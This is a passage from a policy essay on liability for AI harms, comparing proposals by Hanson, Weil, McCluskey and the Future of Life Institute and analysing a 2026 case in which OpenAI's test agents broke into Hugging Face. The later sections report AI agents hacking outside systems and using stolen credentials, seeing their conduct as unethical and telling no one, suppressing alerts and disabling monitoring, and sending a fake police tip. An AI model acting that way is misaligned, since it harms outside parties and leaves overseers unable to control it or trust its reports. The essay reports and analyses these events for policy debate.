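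Supporters answer that the government can revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Weil replies that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the certifiers' technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such officials would have much less need for private certifiers.

This reply is too strong for ordinary harms. A commission doesn't have to know how to build a safe AI to notice that one certifier's clients keep causing data breaches. The reply is more convincing for catastrophes, where there may be no failures to count and officials would have to judge the quality of the inspections instead.

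Revocation is also a weak threat when the accident is unlikely. Suppose a certifier has five clients that each pay it $4 million a year, and its licence is worth $200 million. Requiring one client to take the $200 million precaution would lower that client's yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. Even if the commission always revoked the licence after a catastrophe, this would reduce the certifier's expected loss by only $100,000 a year, while it would lose $4 million a year if the client left for a more lenient certifier.

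The rule that all of a certifier's clients lose protection together adds some pressure. But if most of the leading developers had the same certifier, a commission might hesitate to revoke its licence, because that would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once.

Weil's remedy is compulsory insurance, with insurers doing the certifiers' job. Alternatively, the government could assign each developer a certifier and pay the certifier from a common fund. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient certifier, but certifiers would also stop competing for clients, and Ball is counting on that competition to produce better methods.

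Connecticut has to evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, 18 months after it starts. Officials will probably learn little about catastrophes in that time, but they could learn how many developers volunteer and whether certifiers reject any of them.

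## How AI safety advocates received liability proposals

Hanson offered foom liability as a compromise to people who wanted to stop AI development. Yudkowsky, the best known of them, gave a qualified welcome in a response that Hanson added to his post on Overcoming Bias: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." Worldwide enforcement is a demanding condition, but if only the United States imposed the damages, a developer could avoid them by moving, and Yudkowsky expects a superhuman AI to kill everyone wherever it is built. He also didn't say that he would accept the policy in place of a worldwide shutdown.

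Others who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether liability could replace a pause or licensing. Peter McCluskey prefers foom liability to a pause. The Future of Life Institute wants both liability and government approval. Some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum think the campaign for strict liability distracts safety researchers from more useful legal work.

### McCluskey's case for liability over a ban

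McCluskey would require the world's most ambitious AI laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He guesses that liability would give them a tenth of the ideal incentive, because an accident could do more damage than any company can pay for. A tenth is right for a company with $100 billion to lose and a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. Extinction, at $10 million a life, would cost 800,000 times as much as the company could lose, so his guess can hold for extinction only if precautions against smaller accidents also help to prevent it.

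McCluskey is counting on that overlap. He worries more about a less responsible laboratory that is overconfident about safety than about Google DeepMind training a system that it believes has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The less responsible laboratory's insurer might see a 5% chance that the system will start a minor war, while McCluskey sees a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. If the insurer expected the war to cost $100 billion, it would charge at least $5 billion for full cover. The laboratory would then have a strong reason to make the system safer, even if neither it nor the insurer believed the system might kill everyone.

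McCluskey would also penalise a failed takeover. He imagines an AI that gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals through hacking and blackmail, but people shut it down before it clearly harms anyone innocent. He suggests a penalty of about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Hanson's formula would impose nothing without a victim, so McCluskey's penalty is closer to a fine than to damages.

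He then guesses what would happen if countries agreed to impose strict liability for foom-like accidents:

| Scenario | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to cover the research, and expected damages keep rising |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Laboratories postpone large training runs, but some start-ups avoid the rule |
| Goldilocks | 10% | Development slows by a year or two, and companies do more safety research |
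| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can buy cover |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies build powerful AI regardless of the insurance costs |

McCluskey considers the leaky ban most likely because it's hard to define which software needs insurance. He compares the problem to Uber and Airbnb, which competed with taxis and hotels without meeting the legal definition of either. Safety researchers would gain one to five years, but a more reckless developer might build the first dangerous AI, and he can't tell whether the world would be safer. In the Goldilocks scenario, insurers first want more than $10 billion for a policy. A year later they sell one for $5 billion, and six months after that, several for $3 billion.

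McCluskey gives foom insurance a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he considers a lot given how precarious the situation looks. He doesn't give a comparable estimate for a pause, so his estimate doesn't show that liability is better than a pause. He also admits that some countries might let disreputable insurers sell policies that would never pay out, a problem a direct ban doesn't have.

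An oligopoly looks more likely than McCluskey thought, because Trout expects insurers to offer a single developer little more than $500 million in coverage, a twentieth of McCluskey's minimum. If the law took effect now and let companies insure themselves, Alphabet and Microsoft could keep developing AI, but smaller laboratories would have to stop.

### Three arguments against strict liability

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written while the European Commission's liability directive was still a draft, urged safety researchers to give up on strict liability. Its writers believe AI could cause a global catastrophe, but they would rather work out which precautions the law should require.

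They first argue that strict liability is unfair and achieves little. Developers can't guarantee how a model will behave, so the writers object to holding them liable when they took every reasonable step. They object even more strongly to criminal penalties without fault. They also say they have never heard of a company that stopped doing something because it feared strict civil liability, though Cessna's withdrawal from small planes may be a counterexample. One commenter replied to the fairness argument that somebody has to bear the loss, and if the developer doesn't, an injured stranger will.

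The writers also reject the comparison with blasting and wild animals. People had seen and agreed on those dangers before courts imposed strict liability, whereas AI has caused no global catastrophe and experts disagree about the risk. This is a reasonable prediction of how judges will rule. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, likewise told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Their argument is a weaker guide for legislatures, because waiting for harm makes no sense if the harm might be extinction.

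Last, they argue on political grounds for pursuing proposals with more than a 40% chance of adoption. They put strict liability's chance below 15%, because governments want to win the AI race. Events have partly supported them, since the Commission withdrew even its milder directive and Rhode Island's first strict liability bill died. But even if their odds are right, a law with a 15% chance is the better one to pursue if it would do at least 2.7 times as much good as a law with a 40% chance.

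They would keep liability based on fault but make the developer prove that it took care, as airlines must after an accident. This could work better than they claim. Suppose the company in the running example had $250 billion to lose instead of $100 billion:

| Rule | Yearly saving in expected damages from the precaution |
|---|---|
| Strict liability | $125 million |
| Negligence, if victims can prove fault 60% of the time | $150 million |
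| Negligence, if the company has to prove it took care | $250 million |

Only the last rule makes the $200 million precaution worth buying, and only if courts can judge what care was reasonable. The writers think they can, since American courts have handled complex engineering evidence before, such as evidence on chainsaw safety, but engineers understand chainsaws much better than anyone understands a frontier model.

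### Centrepiece or gap-filler

In 2024 the legal publication Lawfare published a debate about how much AI policy should rely on lawsuits. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) gave lawsuits a secondary role in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they want tort law to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support the regulator afterwards. For example, if a company breaks a safety rule in a way that inspectors can't easily detect and its AI then hurts someone, the court will treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence. Industry may also find it harder to influence courts in many states than one central agency.

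Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that tort law is enough on its own. A company can't pay more than it has, and judges sometimes limit awards further because enormous liability seems unfair. Most cases settle, so courts produce new law slowly. Liability may also favour the company with the worst judgement. Suppose five companies could each earn $500 million by releasing similar systems. Four expect to owe $1 billion in damages, while the fifth wrongly expects to owe $100 million. Only the fifth would expect to profit from a release. A safety rule would apply to that company however much it expected to owe.

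That August, Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece. He argued that a regulator can make companies adopt known precautions but is poorly equipped to make them discover new ones. Under strict liability, a company benefits from any step that prevents harm it would have to pay for, including steps no official has thought of. He also expects regulation to hold back more innovation than liability would for the same reduction in risk, because some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Both arguments are strongest for accidents whose damages the company can afford to pay.

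Weil admits that his insurance requirement, which would increase with a model's dangerous abilities, is partly advance regulation. In practice it would work much like a licence, except that insurers or investors, not officials, would decide whether a developer could deploy its model. The two sides' positions are therefore more similar than their labels suggest, and both want legislatures to clarify the law before courts do.

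Weil listed other gaps in his plan besides catastrophes that give no warning. Companies could move to countries with weaker laws unless governments, especially those of the United States and China, agreed to enforce each other's judgments. Private lawsuits would start to break down if a government nationalised AI. Courts also couldn't deal with some effects of the race between developers. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI might respond by rushing out something harmful, but Meta wouldn't be liable. People who think competition is the main danger therefore have good reason to want other measures in addition to liability.

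Ramakrishnan has since become more critical. In 2026 he called liability by itself "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that others rely on them to find. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate.

### The Future of Life Institute's bills

The Future of Life Institute has long wanted both liability and direct limits on AI. In its March 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, it called for new regulators and liability rules for harm caused by AI, as well as a pause (Fortune, 2023).

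That November, in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*, Fernandez (2023) set out the institute's advice to the European Union. The institute recommended strict liability for general-purpose systems trained with more than 10^23 calculations and called safety requirements before release "crucial". Fernandez also answered the chainsaw argument, arguing that judges usually rely on expert witnesses in technical cases, but even machine learning experts would struggle to explain why a large model produced a particular output. For specialised high-risk systems, the institute preferred negligence with a reversed burden of proof, as the forum writers do.

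The institute's leaders still wanted government approval in early 2026, according to a Canadian parliamentary hearing, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Max Tegmark told the committee to treat AI like medicines, so that companies would have to convince independent experts that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, wanted AI chips to have a built-in shutdown mechanism.

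In July 2026 the institute published two model bills for American states. The stronger one, by Tsalidis, is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims wouldn't have to persuade a court that it is one. Developers would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm":

- at least 100 deaths
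- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Harm from several incidents can count together. If one developer's models killed ten people a month, the developer would reach the threshold for deaths after ten months. Illinois's SB 3444 used similar figures to shield developers instead.

The bill covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, a thousand times the institute's 2023 threshold. It exempts universities, users and businesses that only deploy a model. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the whole amount from any one of them, and that developer could then recover the others' shares. A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes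 involving any copy or modified version, but only for five years. This limit resembles the one on lawsuits over small aircraft, although the bill leaves other legal claims in place after that.

The ARCH Act has no insurance requirement, although the institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), warns that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer could cover. The bill therefore leaves developers as judgment-proof as before. A company with $100 billion would have a strong reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster, but it would decline the $200 million precaution against a $1 trillion one. If two such companies had built the model together, the precaution would save them a combined $100 million, which is still less than it costs.

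The bill also has no extra damages for near misses, which Hanson and Weil would penalize most heavily. Most near misses would fall below its thresholds, so even ordinary strict liability wouldn't apply. The patients in Weil's clinical trial, who suffered $10 million of harm in total, would still have to prove negligence or rely on some other existing claim. So would the victims of an AI that escaped and did $900 million of property damage before anyone stopped it.

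Disruption of critical infrastructure is a partial exception, because the bill sets no minimum cost for it and removes the usual civil penalty limit of $5 million per violation. If an AI seized control of a power grid and caused a serious blackout, a state attorney general could seek a penalty far larger than the damage. Such a penalty could work like Hanson's or Weil's punitive damages, but the bill doesn't require courts to base it on how much worse the accident could have been.

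The second bill, which the institute describes in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), covers smaller harms. It treats frontier models as products, so victims could use existing product liability law, and it lists what courts should consider when deciding whether a model is defective. The Future of Life Institute promotes the bill as a way to make companies careful "WITHOUT creating additional regulation". That may appeal to state legislators who dislike regulation, but the institute's leaders want regulation as well as liability.

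### Groups that want a halt

Campaigners for a halt to AI development generally accept liability as a minor addition to their proposals. The protest movement PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty signed by all UN members and an international agency that would approve large training runs, and listed liability for crimes committed with AI under "other measures". In February 2026, more than 300 people marched through London to demand that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) called the first step towards binding international regulation.

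Malo Bourgon, chief executive of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed liability before a committee of the House of Commons of Canada in November 2025. He said the subject was a little outside his field. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called liability "a useful tool" that makes sense for the increasingly capable systems that come before superintelligence, but he didn't think it would remove the incentives to race. He also explained MIRI's proposal that governments build what *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, possibly for decades.

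*Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, written by an advocate of a shutdown, proposes a far more severe financial scheme. Developers would pay everyone they endanger upfront, since ordinary insurance against extinction would never pay out. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost a developer $10 per person. A 10% chance would cost $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion in total, which no company could pay. The writer would raise the price further to account for what humanity might achieve in the future.

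Like a tax, the scheme would require someone to estimate the risk and make developers everywhere pay. The writer doubts that any existing institution could run it, and therefore wants governments to enforce a worldwide shutdown.

In April 2026 Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that nothing short of an international ban would work. He proposed gathering the specialised chips used for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Stopping 5% of AI research, he wrote, would only slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5% of the people. He also argued that if a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy its chips.

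That is a serious objection to damages that bankrupt one developer after an accident, though it leaves out how the threat of damages might make the others more careful. Yudkowsky doesn't think greater care would be enough, because he believes nobody yet knows how to control a superhuman AI. If he is right, the only adequate precaution is not to build one, so liability would have to be severe enough to stop every developer in every country, which would amount to the ban he wants.

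## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and Washington's turn to liability

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. This is the closest any incident has come to a test of near-miss liability. The agents harmed an outside company, and OpenAI could probably pay for that harm, but agents with the same abilities could have done far more damage to a hospital or a power grid.

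### Who was harmed and who paid

The agents carried out more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were, that they had reached internal datasets and credentials. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts five customer datasets among them. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

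On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and they were looking for the answers to a test of hacking skills. They had also got into an account on each of four other services.

Neither company has publicly estimated the loss. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared later that month, and no payment has apparently become public since. The $100 million is a poor measure of the loss because Delangue wanted the computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences. Any lasting damage to the business seems small, since Nvidia struck a deal in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9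 billion (Fortune, 2026).

Hugging Face has not sued. Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took Delangue's remarks as a hint that Hugging Face was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. There are also commercial reasons not to sue. Delangue called OpenAI a good partner, and Nvidia sells OpenAI chips.

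This is a serious problem for near-miss damages, because a court can multiply an award only if someone sues. Hugging Face would have even less reason to sue under Hanson's version, since most of the money would go to someone else. A private deal for $100 million of computing power would be worth more to the company than winning in court.

The first to sue was Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, which argued on 29 September that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do, according to Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had taken no action. It wants court orders rather than damages, including one forbidding OpenAI to knowingly break into computers through its agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).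 The law LASST is using also requires it to show an injury of its own, and it says its staff lost dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public about the incident.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also seeks penalties. OpenAI may have little profit to give up, since it is operating at a loss. The company calls LASST's suit "completely without merit" and says California has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

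Fifteen other state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena demanding answers from the company. Florida went furthest, asking a court in September, in a lawsuit it had brought in June, to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. So a lawsuit can also lead to something like the pauses and licences that Hanson hoped liability would replace.

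### More than 80 losses of control

California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the agents of attacking code databases, public information websites and a foreign government's health records. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during a test.

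The 80 incidents support Hanson's expectation that near misses will be common, but only for AIs that have a narrow goal and nothing to gain by waiting. The models that attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI described as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, were of this kind, as was the AI in Weil's clinical trial. An AI with long-term plans might have reason to wait, and so might still give no warning.

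The incidents are also evidence about whether companies can keep near misses secret. Hugging Face caught the agents itself and announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI could not have hidden that one. But California says OpenAI has refused to give it details of the others. Lawsuits may encourage such secrecy. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect companies' lawyers to push for less candour about risks, because a public warning can later help prove that the company foresaw the harm.

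### Hanson's conditions applied to Hugging Face

Hanson's formula multiplies damages for each of eight conditions that contributed to the harm. The public record supports some of them much better than others:

| Condition | Evidence | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | The agents took thousands of actions towards a goal | Yes |
| Stole from outsiders | They used stolen credentials and took test answers | Yes, if data is property |
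| Negligent monitoring | California alleges weeks of missed warning signs | Probably |
| Wide scope | The models can do many things, but hacking did the harm | Disputable |
| Deceived people | Agents knew they had gone too far and told no one | Disputable |
| Fought owners for control | They left the test environment, but apparently not to avoid shutdown | Disputable |
| Self-improving | None | No |
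| Greatly changed values | None | No |

The claim that OpenAI monitored its tests negligently rests mostly on allegations. According to LASST's complaint, OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. California says OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, while OpenAI says its own security team noticed the activity. No court has decided who is right, but OpenAI has conceded that the incident shows a need for stronger monitoring during internal tests.

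Deception is harder to judge. Citing a report by METR, which tests AI models, LASST says some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Keeping quiet about that is not quite lying, and a jury could decide either way. As for control, the agents seem to have left their environment to find answers, not to avoid being turned off. OpenAI later reported that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That looks more like a fight for control, but it would count only in a case about harm those agents caused.

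A court could therefore reasonably find two conditions, three or six. The table below uses the same assumed values as before, with M at $10 million and F at 3. The three amounts of harm are also assumptions, because nobody has published the real one:

| Assumed harm (H) | Two conditions | Three conditions | Six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $99 million | $297 million | $8.02 billion |
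| $10 million | $180 million | $540 million | $14.6 billion |
| $100 million | $990 million | $2.97 billion | $80.2 billion |

Raising the harm a hundredfold raises the damages tenfold, but going from two conditions to six raises them 81-fold, so a trial would mostly be about the meaning of words such as "deceived" and "control". At the top of the range, OpenAI would owe eight times its third-quarter revenue for a break-in that did not tamper with any public model.

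The middle of the table is more encouraging for Hanson. Damages of $540 million are about five days of OpenAI's revenue, a painful amount but one it could pay. Suppose a company expected one such bill a year, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve the number of break-ins. The precaution would save the company $270 million a year in damages, so the company would buy it. If the company owed only the $10 million of harm, the precaution would save it $5 million, and it wouldn't buy it. Near-miss damages could therefore persuade companies to take precautions they would otherwise skip, as long as somebody sued.

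The four accounts on other services show a weakness in the formula. In two of them, the agents only read the contents. If the owner of either account sued over a trivial loss, and a court found that two of the conditions were met, M alone would bring the damages to $90 million. But OpenAI would owe nothing for losses of control that hurt no outsider.

### What Weil's method would still need

Weil would base punitive damages on the catastrophe that OpenAI risked, but the public record contains no estimate of how large that risk was. Experts would first have to describe the catastrophe, perhaps a later test in which more capable agents shut down a power grid or copied themselves beyond anyone's reach. They would then have to estimate how likely OpenAI's conduct made it.

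If the estimated chance of a $1 trillion disaster were 1 in 1,000, the expected uninsurable harm would be $1 billion, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be $10 million. Both probabilities are invented, and nothing published so far could show which is closer to the truth.

The court would also need to estimate the compensable harm expected from such testing. It could start with the 80 losses of control, but it would also need the number of tests in which agents stayed under control, to calculate a rate, and the cost of each incident. Hugging Face could supply one of those costs. The elasticity may be the easiest part to estimate here, since better containment and monitoring would probably have reduced both the ordinary harm and the larger risk.

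Existing law might allow some punitive damages without any of this. California accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without enough safeguards, and a jury that believed this might find the company reckless. But if Hugging Face proved a loss of $10 million, a single-digit ratio would limit punitive damages to $90 million. That award would punish OpenAI for what it did to Hugging Face, and any match with the size of the catastrophic risk would be a coincidence.

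### The White House prefers lawsuits

The Trump administration responded to the incidents by arguing for liability instead of new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He also said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI laboratories (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has also said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

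On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences for those that didn't. Prompt disclosure would help victims sue, but a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing near miss would want to know the penalty for not reporting it.

This sounds like Hanson's position, since he also prefers liability to permits. But Hanson wanted to change the law by adding strict liability, extra damages and compulsory insurance, while the administration relies on existing law. Bessent's promise not to shield companies also doesn't address harms larger than a company can pay for. If a company with $100 billion faced a $1 trillion judgment, $900 billion would go unpaid, and Trout doubts that any government could refuse to help after such a disaster.

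Several experts doubt that current law covers rogue agents. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent breaks in by itself. Stanciuc reports that Weil, now at the University of Houston, fears an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland it was unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

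Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more optimistic about civil cases. He told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could hold AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He agreed that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws. He urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so even he seems to think existing law isn't enough.

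Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST relies on this rule, but the rule doesn't make developers strictly liable. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's hacking law, which applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes others to, so OpenAI will presumably answer that it didn't know.

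### Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of that hearing. Graham reported that it would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Hawley had said beforehand that developers would be held responsible for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. According to Stanciuc, developers would have to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities.

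Those two standards could produce different verdicts. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious danger, so Hugging Face would need evidence that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous and continued anyway. Failing to set reasonable limits can be ordinary carelessness, which Hugging Face might prove just by showing that another company would have stopped. Under either standard, a court would have to judge what a careful laboratory does, which Hanson thinks courts can't do well. OpenAI could argue that it had a good reason to remove limits, because it was measuring how well its models could hack.

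The criminal penalties are the most original part. A fine is worth no more than the company can pay, but the threat of prison would matter to a manager even if the company were bankrupt. The penalties could therefore deter people whom damages don't, if they reach individuals. Hawley described them as covering companies, or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. If prosecutors had to prove that the agent was deployed for that purpose, they couldn't use the law against a company whose agent broke in without being told to.

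The bill is also limited to hacking, so it would cover an agent that shut down a bank, one of Hawley's examples, but not one that helped somebody make a biological virus. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties argued that liability would give AI companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Other Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China.

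Hawley is at odds with the White House, but his bill could make the White House's policy work better. If the administration wants lawsuits to keep companies careful, victims need a law under which they can win.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in early October. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This is strict liability, which Hanson and Weil both want. Wu reports that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

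The Hugging Face case would be much simpler under such a law. The company would have to show that OpenAI's agents had broken in and what it had lost, but nobody would need to establish what OpenAI knew in July. Even with that evidence, the company might decide not to sue. If it did sue and proved a $10 million loss, compensation would cost OpenAI about two hours' revenue. Strict liability makes a developer pay only for harm that occurred, so Congress would have to add something like Hanson's or Weil's damages to charge it for an accident that nearly happened.

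### The SAFE AI Act and open weights

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, combines liability with direct regulation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that the draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models or require limits on how fast their abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In effect, the draft treats liability as a supplement to regulation, as van der Merwe and colleagues do.

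The words "unintended actions" fit the Hugging Face break-in well, since OpenAI didn't ask its agents to attack anyone. Like Rhode Island's H 5224, the wording also addresses part of the libertarian objection about misuse.

Another objection is that the draft would end open-weight models, because their publishers can't monitor or recall the copies. If people ran 100,000 copies of a model, and each copy had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of doing $1 million of unintended damage, the publisher would owe an average of $10 million a year for a product it gave away.

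Hugging Face's experience is an argument for keeping open-weight models available. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. American liability might stop American companies from publishing models like it without stopping Chinese companies.

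But "end" is too strong if Congress limits the liability. It could exempt small models, excuse a publisher when someone else's changes to the model caused the harm, or stop the liability after five years, as the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act does. The most capable models are a harder case because, if a published model could do what OpenAI's agents did, thousands of strangers could run it with no one watching. The publisher would then know less about the next break-in than OpenAI knew about this one.
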